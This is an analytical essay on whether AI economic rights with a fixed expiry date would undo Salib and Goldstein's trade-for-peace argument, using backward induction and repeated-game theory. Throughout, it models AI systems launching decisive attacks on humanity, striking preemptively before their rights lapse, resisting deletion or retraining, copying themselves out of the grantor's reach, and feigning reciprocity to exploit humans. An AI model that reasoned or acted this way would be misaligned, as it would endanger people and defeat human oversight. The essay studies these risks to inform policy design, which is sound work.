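# Endgame defection when AI economic rights have a known expiry date

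## What are AI economic rights, and why might they have an end date?

AI economic rights are an AI system's rights to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (civil suits for compensation for wrongful harm) in its own name. Corporations already have these rights. The main argument for extending them to AI comes from the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, posted in 2024 and published in the Virginia Law Review in 2026. They argue on grounds of human safety and take no view on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything. They claim that if an AI with its own goals can trade with people and count on keeping what it earns, continued trade may be worth more to both sides than a fight.

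That claim depends on the trade continuing with no known last round, but laws often have end dates. A legislature nervous about such a novel step might grant the rights for ten years and promise to review them. No such regime exists, and there seems to be no published proposal that works out how an expiry date would affect the incentives. Any answer has to apply established results about repeated dealings to a hypothetical design in which an AI system holds the rights and humans grant them.

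Current law gives AI systems no recognised way to own anything or to contract in their own names, and they are the property of whoever made them. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have also enacted laws denying AI legal personhood, and bills were pending in several other states in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for one such bill. Its sponsor wanted to make clear that AI systems "are not persons and cannot hold legal rights", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026).

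### The game without rights

Salib and Goldstein focus on AI systems of what they call moderate power. People can switch off a weaker system. A much stronger one could overpower humanity at little risk to itself, and might need nothing that humans sell. Moderate power covers the wide range between these, where humans and AI systems could badly hurt each other and neither could be sure of winning.

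Suppose a company owns an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent. A replacement with 80 per cent overlap would be far more valuable, so the company has a strong reason to delete or retrain its current AI. Deletion or retraining would defeat the AI's goals, so the AI has a reason to resist, and resistance would lead governments to side with the company. Each party can foresee this and has a reason to act first.

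Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each player can either attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything that stops the other player from pursuing its goals, which for humans includes shutting AIs down or retraining them. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker uses full force, because a limited attack invites a counterattack. Such a *decisive attack* permanently disables the other side and ends the game, so the attacker can't be punished in court or in a later round.

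If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000, in arbitrary units of value. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing.

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by refraining. If humans refrain, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by refraining. Attacking is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it gives the AI a higher payoff whatever humans do. The payoffs are symmetrical, so attacking is also dominant for humans, and both attack. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium* because neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. Whichever player stopped attacking would drop from 1,000 to 0. Both would get 3,000 if they both refrained, but that is not an equilibrium because either could get 5,000 by attacking instead. A game is a *prisoner's dilemma* when each player has a dominant strategy and the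 result is worse for both than another possible outcome.

Only the order of the payoffs matters here, not the exact figures, and that order is an assumption. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the same standoff could be modeled as a game of chicken, or as an assurance game in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to fix. That is a fair way to test a remedy, but it means their prediction of conflict by default depends on payoffs they chose.

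Two simpler remedies fail in this setting. Threatening a misbehaving AI with penalties adds little, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Giving it only a right not to be deleted helps under some payoffs but not others. In the modelled version of that regime, humans still exploit the AI's labour but treat it less harshly, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting (1,500 against 1,000), and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone (3,500 against 3,000). If the reward for a lone attack drops from 5,000 to 3,999, however, no split works: giving the AI the 1,000 it could get by fighting leaves humans with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. An AI would also have trouble trusting such a right, because whatever it gains comes at humans' expense, and it would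 expect them to take the right back when they could.

### How trade changes the payoffs

An ordinary sale between strangers is a prisoner's dilemma too. If the seller delivers and the buyer pays, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If the buyer takes the goods without paying, the buyer gets 5 and the seller gets 0. Those payoffs are reversed if the seller takes the money without delivering. Rational strangers would expect to be cheated, so they wouldn't trade.

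Contract law changes the payoffs. The cheated party can sue and the court makes the cheater pay compensation, but the lawsuit costs both of them something, so a one-sided breach now leaves each with 2. Performing the contract is now the dominant strategy, because it yields 3 rather than 2 against an honest partner and 2 rather than 1 against a cheat.

| Outcome | War game, no rights | Sale without contract law | Sale with contract law |
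|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3,000 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One defects | 5,000 for the defector, 0 for the other | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Both defect | 1,000 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Nobody could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other. As Salib told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?" He and Goldstein have in mind ordinary contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing time for its own projects in return for a new vaccine. If someone broke a deal of that size, there would still be courts to enforce it. The AI would also need property rights, because it gains nothing from a bargain if its owner can seize the proceeds, and tort rights, because an offer from someone free to destroy it is closer to a threat.

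Still, an honest trade yields only 3, far less than the 5,000 from a perfectly successful surprise attack. But trade can be repeated, while a decisive attack can happen only once. Salib and Goldstein therefore combine the games, so that in every round each side may attack, cheat or deal honestly, and another round follows unless somebody attacks. A single round is called the *stage game*, and the whole series is a *repeated game*. After 1,667 honest trades, a side has gained 5,001, which is more than it would have gained from the attack.

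In the interview, Salib imagines the two sides choosing between war and trade every day. At that pace, 1,667 trades would take about four and a half years, but it would be a mistake to treat this as a real timeline, because the paper describes its payoffs as schematic and also discusses the possibility of many billions of human–AI agreements. The general argument, that peace is the better choice if enough trade lies ahead, still applies with other numbers.

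Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting, which means counting a later gain as less than the same gain today. They say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more trades before cooperation wins, but that holds only if the discount is small enough. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before it, an endless series of trades starting at 3 has a total value of 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. A party that discounts each successive trade by more than 0.06 per cent (roughly 20 per cent a year at one trade a day) would never reach 5,000.

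The paper also assumes that an attack replaces everything the attacker has earned so far, which matters more once there is an end date. A party that attacks after years of trade finishes with 5,000 in total, rather than 5,000 plus its earlier gains. The appendix gives a three-round example in which an honest trade brings 4 and a lone attack brings 10. Three honest rounds bring 12, which is more than 10, so peace survives even in the final round. But an attack doesn't usually erase earlier gains from trade, such as vaccines already delivered or computations already run. If a party keeps the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third leaves it with 18, compared with 12 if it trades honestly. Salib and Goldstein themselves note elsewhere in the paper that the peaceful result needs a game with no predetermined number of rounds.

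Even if the rights never expire, they add a peaceful equilibrium without removing the warlike one. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking too (a payoff of 1,000 rather than 0). The game becomes a *stag hunt*, in which each side wants to cooperate provided that the other will, so the outcome depends heavily on what each side believes about the other's future conduct. Salib and Goldstein expect the far larger rewards of trade to lead both sides to choose peace, and they favour granting the rights early, before any AI is dangerous, as a visible sign of good faith.

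They cite evidence from human affairs that trade restrains violence. Indian cities with a long history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are somewhat encouraging, but none of those people could end the relationship for good with one move, and the whole model depends on that possibility.

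### Why a legislature might set an expiry date

A cautious legislator would want a sunset out of worry that granting AIs rights might be irreversible. Salib and Goldstein discuss this worry, though they do not propose a sunset. Once AIs own assets and deal with people as independent parties, society might find it very hard to agree to take the rights away. Salib and Goldstein answer that a frightening enough incident would unite people behind doing so. They may be right, but a legislature might reasonably prefer a way to end the rights that doesn't require a disaster first.

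Temporary statutes are an old and common tool. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, traces them from colonial assemblies to the USA PATRIOT Act, and observes that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent statutes is the default. A permanent law continues until the legislature repeals it, while a temporary one ends unless the legislature renews it. This difference has large effects because passing legislation is so laborious.

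An expiry date makes mistakes easier to undo, because letting a law lapse takes less political effort than repealing it. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry defended an expiry date on a tax law by arguing that, without one, the president or a single house could block repeal. The argument would be stronger for AI rights, because by the time anyone regretted granting them, wealthy AIs and their human trading partners would have a stake in keeping them.

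A sunset also lets lawmakers learn before they commit. Alexander Hamilton praised the constitutional limit of two years on army funding because it would force Congress to debate the need for a standing army repeatedly. Gersen recommends temporary measures particularly for newly recognised risks, where the first judgement is likely to be wrong and better information is coming. AI rights fit that description rather well. Gersen also thinks a temporary measure is almost certainly easier to pass initially than a permanent one, and a wavering legislator might agree to a ten-year trial of something she would never support for good.

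Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on the permanent law that applies once it expires, and on whether certain key legislators find that law acceptable. For AI rights, the permanent law is today's, under which an AI is property. If those legislators find that acceptable, the rights could lapse however well the trading had gone. The holder's *lapse value*, meaning what it can expect once the rights end, might then be deletion.

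Laws with expiry dates can be repealed early or extended. England introduced its first bankruptcy discharge in 1705 for three years, then extended it several times. Congress passed the first American bankruptcy statute for a five-year term but repealed it after three years. The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapsed after its full ten years, while Congress renewed most of the expiring PATRIOT Act provisions in 2006. From this record, an AI could not be sure that its rights would be renewed, or even that they would last the full term.

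Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law and every constitution should expire after 19 years. James Madison objected, among other things, that the approach of the date would bring instability and violent struggles for power. Gersen finds this objection weak, and history supports him for ordinary statutes. Rules on Irish butter imports, for example, have come up for renewal without violence. The objection may be stronger for AI economic rights because AIs, unlike the merchants affected by those rules, might be able to launch a decisive attack before their rights expire.

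A grantor that wants to be able to end the rights can design them in several ways. Under a *fixed sunset*, the rights end on a date known from the start unless the grantor grants them again. Under *chance renewal*, they continue from one period to the next with a known probability below one. Under a *rolling horizon*, they are always guaranteed for a further period, say five years, so ending them requires that much notice. Under *automatic extension*, they continue unless someone with the power to end them does so.

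## Why does a known end date undo cooperation?

A fixed expiry date creates a last round of trade, and the peaceful equilibrium that Salib and Goldstein describe depends on there being no last round. They think an open-ended game is a plausible model because human work could stay useful to AIs for a very long time, perhaps even after AIs become better at every task. They may be right, but a legislature could still end the trade while both sides had plenty to gain from it.

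Salib and Goldstein discuss something like an expiry date in a footnote, but for a weaker right. The AI there has only a right not to be deleted, and it expects humans to withdraw that right eventually. They suggest modelling this as a series of rounds with the right in place, followed by a final round of the war game without rights. They conclude that an AI expecting this ending will attack, and that humans, foreseeing this, will attack too. Expiring economic rights have the same structure, except that everyone knows the date.

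The standard way to analyse such a game is *backward induction*, which means solving the last round first and then working back one round at a time, treating the later results as settled. LessWrong's *prisoners dilemma* gives the textbook case, a prisoner's dilemma played 100 times. Both players defect in round 100 because cooperating cannot earn them anything in a later round. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning carries back to round 1. The result is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing their own strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

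### Ten thousand trades with a last one

Suppose the rights last for exactly 10,000 trades, with the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein use. An honest trade gives each side 3. A lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing, while a mutual attack gives each side 1,000. When the rights lapse, the two sides return to the war game, which ends in mutual attack, so the lapse value is 1,000 for each side. Suppose also that a side keeps its earnings from trade even if it attacks later.

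In round 10,000, a side that trades honestly with an honest partner gets 3 from the trade and then the lapse value of 1,000, or 1,003 in total. If it attacks instead, it gets 5,000. If the other side attacks, trading gets it nothing and attacking gets it 1,000.

| Move in the last round | Payoff if the other side trades honestly | Payoff if the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trade honestly | 1,003 | 0 |
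| Cheat on the contract | 1,002 | 0 |
| Attack | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Attacking is the best move in both columns, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000. The 29,997 that each has already earned from trading doesn't affect the choice, because each side keeps it whatever it does next.

In round 9,999, both sides can work out that the next round will bring them 1,000 each. Trading honestly now therefore brings 3 + 1,000 = 1,003, while attacking an honest partner brings 5,000. These are the same figures as in the last round, so both sides attack in round 9,999 too. The same reasoning applies to round 9,998 and every round before it, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium both sides attack in round 1 and never trade. Each side ends up with 1,000 instead of the 31,000 it would have received from honest trade to the end.

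A longer term would not restore cooperation. With a million trades, full cooperation would be worth 3,001,000 to each side, but in the last round trading would still yield 1,003 and attacking 5,000, so the same backward induction would apply. The prospect of more trade makes peace more attractive when there is no end date. Under a fixed term, that prospect is worth something only if each side expects the other to keep trading, and the induction removes that expectation.

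An AI with economic rights would have many trading partners, but fear of a bad reputation may not keep it honest if everyone knows when those rights expire. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a game in which only reputation can support cooperation. In each round, players meet in pairs, and one of them can pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. No pair meets twice, so nobody can repay a gift directly, but a donor in one round may be a recipient in the next. If everyone knows how many rounds there are, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is never to give, even when all players can see one another's full records.

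With no last round, public records can sustain giving if players refuse to help anyone who has ever refused, and if the discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one, is at least *c*/*b*, the cost of a gift divided by its value to the recipient. If a gift costs 1 and is worth 4, players need to value the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. Zhu and colleagues point out that never giving is still an equilibrium, so an open horizon makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. But a good reputation helps a player only in later rounds, so players have no reputational reason to give in a round they know is the last.

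### Striking before the other side does

The same danger appears if the two sides trade for years and only start to worry near the end. Suppose each plans to trade honestly until round 10,000 and attack then. Each would finish with 29,997 from trade and 1,000 from the mutual attack, or 30,997. A side that attacked one round sooner would give up a trade worth 3 but catch the other unprepared. It would finish with 29,994 + 5,000 = 34,994, which is 3,997 more than by waiting.

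The other side can make the same calculation, so it has a reason to attack in round 9,998, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Moving first is so attractive because it means giving up only one trade. If a single round of trade were worth more than 4,000, neither side would gain by attacking earlier, and in the last round, trading honestly with an honest partner would also be better than attacking.

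Waiting is dangerous because the victim of a lone attack does worse than it would in an open fight (a payoff of 0 rather than 1,000). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a similar problem, raised by Philip Pettit, about groups deciding whether to disarm. Everyone is better off if all disarm, but a lone holdout can subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. A side that keeps trading in good faith as the expiry date approaches takes the same risk.

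Suppose one side is sure that the other will trade honestly to the last day. With *k* trades left, continued peace is worth 3*k* + 1,000 to it, compared with 5,000 for attacking now. Attacking now is worth more once 1,333 or fewer trades remain, which at one trade a day would be the last three years and eight months in this schematic example. The trusting side would gain even more by waiting until the last round to attack, but it could not count on the other side to wait as well.

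Salib and Goldstein mention that a side that can strike first doesn't want to wait too long, but gains from taking time to plan its attack well. An expiry date announced ten years ahead gives both sides plenty of time to plan and lets each estimate when the other might act.

The expiry date may also change who would win a conflict. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) draws on a standard idea from the theory of war. A party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so a declining party may prefer to act while it still can. Under a fixed sunset, the AI knows in advance when its power will decline. An AI that owns money and computing capacity and employs people the day before its rights expire may own nothing the day after.

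Humans could have the opposite worry at the same time, if AI systems were growing more capable throughout the term. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian's view that Sparta went to war out of fear of Athens's growing power. They argue that economic rights avoid the trap because trade makes both sides better off. That argument is persuasive while both sides still expect a lot of trade, but it weakens as the expiry date approaches.

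### If an attacker loses what it has earned

All these sums assume that an attacker keeps its earlier gains. If it loses them, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that trades honestly in the last round of the 10,000-trade game finishes with 31,000 in total, and one that attacks an honest partner finishes with 5,000. The last round then has a peaceful equilibrium, and a longer term helps keep the peace because an attacker has more to lose.

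*The case for AI property rights* argues that an AI with wages and property has a reason not to revolt, because a revolution would threaten the system in which it built up its assets and trading relationships. That seems right, at least for assets such as bank balances and contractual claims, which are worth little without banks and courts, but it seems less true of gains that a side has already used.

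A partial loss can be enough to deter an attack. In the last round, attacking an honest partner brings 3,997 more than trading with it. Trading is therefore better if the attack would also destroy more than 3,997 of the attacker's earlier gains of 29,997, which is just over 13 per cent of them. An AI with most of its wealth in ordinary property might easily lose that much.

An expiry date weakens this restraint on the AI just when it matters most. If the right to own property lapses with the other rights, the AI will soon lose its savings even if it stays peaceful. Only wealth it would keep after expiry gives it a reason to hold back. The restraint on humans is stronger because they keep their property after the AI's rights lapse.

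Even if an attacker would lose everything it had earned, peace still depends on trust, because the last round is then a stag hunt, like the game with no end date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both moves as equally likely, should make the safer move if that move's two possible payoffs add up to more than the two from cooperating.

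In Salib and Goldstein's three-round example, the payoffs are 10 and 2 for attacking, and 12 and 0 for honest trade. Both pairs add up to 12, so neither choice is risk-dominant, although Salib and Goldstein describe the peaceful outcome as risk-dominant. With 10,000 trades, the totals calculated the same way are 31,000 for trading and 6,000 for attacking, so peace is risk-dominant by a wide margin. How much an attacker would lose is therefore one of the most important unknowns in the problem.

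### What courts can still enforce

Cooperation doesn't unravel in an ordinary sale under an enforceable contract, because contract law makes performance the dominant strategy in every round, including the last. Backward induction from honest performance in round 10,000 therefore leads to honest performance in every earlier round. If ordinary breach of contract were the only danger, the rights could have a known expiry date and people could still trade with AIs until the last day.

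Contracts can stay reliable until the rights expire only if the statute lets courts hear claims after that date about earlier breaches. A lawsuit takes months or years, so if an AI's right to sue ended on the same day as its other rights, a buyer who refused to pay in the final month could wait for the case to collapse.

Endgame defection is a problem in cases where courts can't help, the most serious of which is a decisive attack. An AI system too weak to mount one doesn't pose this danger, whatever expiry date the law sets.

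Courts also can't punish shirking that nobody can prove. An AI might run fewer checks on a vaccine design than it had promised, or a company might supply slower computing than the AI had paid for. Suppose that a cheat whom the court catches gets 2, as before, while one who escapes detection gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. It then pays to cheat an honest partner whenever the chance of detection is below two-thirds. (At exactly two-thirds, cheating brings 3 on average, the same as performing.)

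In an open-ended relationship, suspicion alone can deter this kind of cheating, because a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere next time. That threat disappears in the last round. But such cheating does much less harm than an attack. Even if both sides cheat, each still gets 1 from the exchange and can go on trading.

An AI whose rights are about to expire would also have a reason to move its assets out of the grantor's reach. It might send money to a country that doesn't recognise the expiry, or copy itself onto computers that the grantor can't find. A court order to bring the assets back would achieve little if nobody could enforce it. The move might be purely defensive, but the grantor could see it as preparation for an attack and attack first.

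### Why long contracts and credit dry up first

A contract that runs past the expiry date is enforceable only until that date. After that, anything still due has the same payoffs as a sale without contract law. A party that has already received what it was promised can keep it and refuse to pay, which brings 5 rather than 3 and leaves the other party with nothing. Anyone who foresees this will refuse to perform first.

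Under a ten-year grant, a lender could safely make a seven-year loan only in the first three years. A one-year service contract would be safe for the first nine years, and an immediate exchange of goods for money would be safe until the last day. Longer commitments would therefore disappear before shorter ones, and some would never be possible. An AI that wanted to borrow for a data centre with a 15-year payback would struggle to find a lender even on the day it received its rights.

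Credit is especially vulnerable because the lender hands over all the money at the start and then waits to be repaid. Lenders could insist on full repayment before expiry, but the longest loan they could offer would get shorter every year.

Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of something similar in early modern Portugal. The Inquisition took all the assets of the people it condemned, many of them wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign creditors could not recover what they had lent to an imprisoned merchant, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody knew whom the Inquisition would arrest next, whereas lenders to an AI would know the expiry date from the start. They could plan around it, so credit would probably shrink gradually rather than collapse.

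Some trade can survive without contract law if both parties hand over their goods at the same moment. Salib and Goldstein observe that this requirement severely limits what people can agree to. Developing a vaccine, for example, takes far longer than transferring a payment, so the two can't be exchanged simultaneously.

Traders can also limit their losses by never leaving much for the other side to take. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a single deal between humans and a superintelligent AI that no court can punish. Humans can produce either a surplus of zinc for trade or just enough for themselves. If they produce the surplus, the AI steals it, because it gains more by stealing than by buying. If they produce very little, stealing isn't worth the effort, and any trade takes place in two stages. Humans can thus get the AI to cooperate by threatening to produce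 nothing.

As expiry approached, both AIs and people would have a reason to trade in small batches like this. Smaller batches would keep some exchange going but shrink the gains that are supposed to make peace worthwhile. The 10,000-trade example leaves this out because every trade in it, including the last, is worth 3. If later trades were worth less than earlier ones, continued peace would lose its advantage over an immediate attack even sooner.

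### The grantor's own temptations

Humans could also break off cooperation, and could do so without attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a future government might tax AIs so heavily that their contract and property rights became trivial. But they note that foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants have secure economic rights in many countries, despite lacking some or all political rights. Few governments tax them at such rates, because doing so would destroy the benefits of letting them trade.

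This protection depends on how much trade is left. Suppose humans gain 3 from every trade and the AI saves 1 of the 3 it earns. After 7,500 of the 10,000 trades, the AI has saved 7,500, and the remaining 2,500 trades are worth 7,500 to humans. From the next trade onwards, humans would gain more by confiscating the savings than by continuing to trade, if the AI couldn't retaliate.

An AI that expected its savings to become human property when its rights lapsed would spend them or move them abroad before that date. The grantor would therefore have a reason to seize the savings earlier rather than wait, which would give the AI a reason to spend them earlier still. As with the decisive attack, each side does better by acting just before the other.

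The grantor could also accept the AI's work and then let the rights lapse before paying for it. For example, an AI might spend the last three years of the term developing a drug in return for a share of 20 years of sales. If the rights lapse on schedule, it loses its claim to the money just as sales begin, without the legislature having to vote for confiscation.

Salib and Goldstein worry that humans might grant a right against deletion insincerely, intending to withdraw it later. With a sunset, a sincere grant could end the same way. Legislators who meant to renew the rights could reach the tenth year and find that letting them lapse was worth more than renewing them. If the law then went back to treating the AI as its maker's property, the company that built it would recover a valuable system, perhaps much improved over the decade, and would have good reason to lobby against renewal. Businesses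 that bought from the AI or sold to it would have reason to lobby for renewal. A model that treats "humans" as a single player leaves out this disagreement, which could decide whether the rights are renewed.

An AI that foresaw this would ask for payment in advance and avoid long projects. People would then gain less from trade before the rights expired, even if nobody confiscated anything.

### What the argument takes for granted

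Apart from the question of what an attacker keeps, the unravelling of the 10,000-trade game rests on five premises:

- Both sides know which round is the last, and this is *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. A holder that thinks the legislature may renew its rights doesn't know which round is the last.
- Both sides are rational, and this too is common knowledge. In the last round, a side needs only its own rationality to see that attacking is best. In the round before, it also has to expect the other side to be rational in the last round. Carrying the argument back to round 1 takes nearly 10,000 layers of such expectations.
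- The last round has only one equilibrium. If it could end either well or badly, as it can when an attacker would lose most of its wealth, the two sides could make the good ending depend on honest behaviour earlier.
- Each side cares only about its own material payoff. Mohseni models an AI that gives some weight to human welfare, and his formula fits the last round easily. If humans are trading honestly, the AI prefers to trade only if it gives their payoff about 80 per cent of the total weight and its own payoff the other 20 per cent. Mohseni cautions that any such figure depends on the units in which one measures the two payoffs.
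- Neither side can bind itself in advance. An enforceable promise not to attack would solve the problem, but an ordinary contract can't provide one.

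## Would rational parties really defect from the start?

Two of those five premises, that the last round is known and that it has only one possible outcome, depend mostly on how the legislature designs the expiry. The other three are about the parties, and game theorists have questioned all three, partly because the conclusion is so hard to believe.

### The chain store and the centipede

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. Each town has one local firm that could open a rival shop, and the firms decide one after another, knowing everything that has happened. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) gives the payoffs. If a firm stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5 in that town. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which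 gives both 0.

In the 20th town a price war would cost the chain 2 and deter nobody, so the chain shares the market and the firm enters. The same reasoning then applies to the 19th town, and so on back to the first, so all 20 firms enter and the chain finishes with 40. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few entrants to frighten off the rest. Even after 11 price wars, it would finish with 45 if the other nine firms then stayed out. This conflict between logic and intuition is called the *chain-store paradox*.

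Rosenthal made a similar point with another game, now called the *centipede*. The economist Robert Sugden (1991) gives a short version. Ann can stop the game at once, or pay £1 so that the bank gives Bob £10. Bob can then stop, or pay £1 so that the bank gives Ann £10. Finally, Ann has the same choice she had at the start.

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 0 | 0 |
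| Bob stops | −1 | 10 |
| Ann stops at her second move | 9 | 9 |
| Ann pays at both moves | 8 | 19 |

At her second move Ann would stop, since £9 is better than £8. Bob would therefore stop on the move before, to get £10 rather than £9. Knowing this, Ann would stop at her first move, to get nothing rather than lose £1. Both would then get nothing, when they could have had £9 each.

Rosenthal answers that nobody can predict another person's moves with certainty, so a player should put a probability on each later move and work backwards. In his own, longer centipede game, he supposes that players usually pick the better move, and do so more reliably when more is at stake. With his numbers, the player at the last move has a 10 per cent chance of carrying on instead of stopping. That chance makes carrying on a little more attractive one move earlier, where its probability is 22 per cent, and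 it is about 36 per cent the move before that. The probability reaches 100 per cent before the calculation gets back to the first move.

Small doubts probably would not build up like this before an expiry date. In round 9,999 of the 10,000-trade game, a side can attack an honest partner for 5,000, or trade for 3 and attack in the last round. Waiting is better only if that side is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the other will still trade honestly in the last round. But trading honestly in that round means giving up 3,997, and on Rosenthal's own assumption such a large mistake should be rare.

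### Evidence against the premise

Suppose that Ann surprises Bob by paying at her first move. According to the proof, a rational Ann would never do this. Sugden says that Bob must conclude that Ann is irrational, or that she thinks he is, or that she thinks he thinks she is. If he thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she will pay again, he should pay too. And if Ann can foresee that reaction, paying at her first move was sensible.

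Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, object to the induction in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim and Brunnschweiler, 2022) summarises their argument that a player may cooperate to signal willingness to keep cooperating, and that the two may then play *tit-for-tat* for a while, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. A cooperative first move is evidence against the common belief in rationality that the induction relies on, so players can't use the induction to decide how to respond to one.

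The mathematician Robert Aumann defended backward induction in 1995 by proving that players who move one at a time reach the backward-induction outcome if they have common knowledge that each would choose rationally at every possible move, including moves that never arise. His critics replied that this knowledge could not survive a surprising move. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) calls that objection unsound and offers a proof for the centipede that avoids talking about moves nobody makes. He considers the latest move that players with common knowledge of rationality could reach. If it isn't the first move, whoever moved just before it knew that play would go no further and that stopping would therefore give them a higher payoff. A rational player would have stopped, so the latest move they could reach must be the first.

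The proof seems right, but knowledge in it means absolute certainty. Sugden's position is compatible with the proof, because he denies that players of such a game can have common knowledge of rationality, not that the conclusion follows from it. His reason is that Ann can't show that stopping is better for her without some idea of what Bob would do if she carried on.

Later defenders of the backward induction argument have tried to use weaker assumptions. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) rebuilds it for players who merely lack the belief that they will be irrational later. In *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009) rely on a belief in the other player's rationality that survives surprises.

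No AI could be certain that a legislature is rational, let alone that the legislature is certain of the AI's certainty. Even a very small gap in common knowledge about the number of rounds can make cooperation possible, according to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Backward induction over ten thousand rounds therefore seems a poor way to predict behavior in the first years of a grant. It is more convincing for the last few weeks, when far fewer rounds remain.

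Asheim and Brunnschweiler add that the objection works only if the same player moves more than once. If a third person made the final move in the centipede, Bob could learn nothing from Ann's surprising first move about what that person would do. This matters for a long grant, because by the tenth year a different legislature would probably be in office, and the AI's maker might have replaced it with a successor. Honest trade between the original parties would then be weak evidence about how the later ones would behave.

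### A small chance that the other side reciprocates

In experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players commonly cooperate for at least a while. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that this can be rational if one player is slightly unsure what kind of player the other is. Their players are abstract, but suppose they are humans and an AI making trades that no court can enforce. The humans assign probability *q* to the AI being a kind that can only play tit-for-tat, and probability 1 − *q* to it being a kind that calculates how to maximize its total payoff.

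On their scale, mutual honesty brings each side 1 and mutual cheating brings 0. A lone cheat gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the victim gets *b*, which is below 0. They also assume that *a* + *b* is less than 2, so that taking turns to exploit each other is worse than steady honesty. The proof then goes as follows:

1. If the AI ever reveals that it is the calculating kind, backward induction works again. Both sides cheat until the end and get 0 from then on.
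2. If humans cheat, the AI cheats in the next round whichever kind it is. A tit-for-tat AI does so automatically, and a calculating AI does so because forgiving them would give it away.
3. With *n* rounds left, humans who have just been honest can stay honest until the AI cheats and then cheat for ever. This earns them *n* if the AI plays tit-for-tat, and costs them *b* at worst if it doesn't. Their expected payoff is therefore at least *qn* + *b*. If they have just cheated, they must first put up with one round of retaliation, and the minimum is *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.
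4. A calculating AI can imitate tit-for-tat. Its total then stays within *a* − *b* of the humans' total, so it can expect at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*.
5. If the calculating AI cheats first, it gets at most *a* now and nothing afterwards. If it stays honest, it gets at least *b* now and then the minimum from step 4 with one round fewer, which comes to *q*(*n* − 2) + 4*b* − *a*. Honesty is better whenever more than (2*a* − 4*b*)/*q* + 2 rounds remain.
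6. Humans can therefore count on honest treatment until about that point. Cheating before then costs them something each time, so they can't do it often. The number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game.

In some equilibria, humans occasionally cheat in the early rounds. Kreps and colleagues show that any such equilibrium is worse than another in which nobody cheats until the final rounds.

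In the sale without contract law, honest trade brings each side 3, mutual cheating brings each 1, and a lone cheat gets 5 while the victim gets 0. Converted to this scale, those payoffs become *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.5. If humans think there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI reciprocates, a calculating AI stays honest until about 62 rounds remain. If they think the chance is 1 per cent, it stays honest until about 602 remain. These figures are the same for 10,000 trades as for a million.

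These limits can be much higher than the amount of cheating we should expect. In one case from Kreps and colleagues, humans would be certain of facing tit-for-tat, so cheating should occur only in the last round, but the formula allows for cheating in ten. They also show that the doubt can be very indirect. Even if humans know that the AI is calculating, it will keep imitating tit-for-tat as long as it is unsure whether they know. The humans will pretend to be fooled because they profit from the imitation too.

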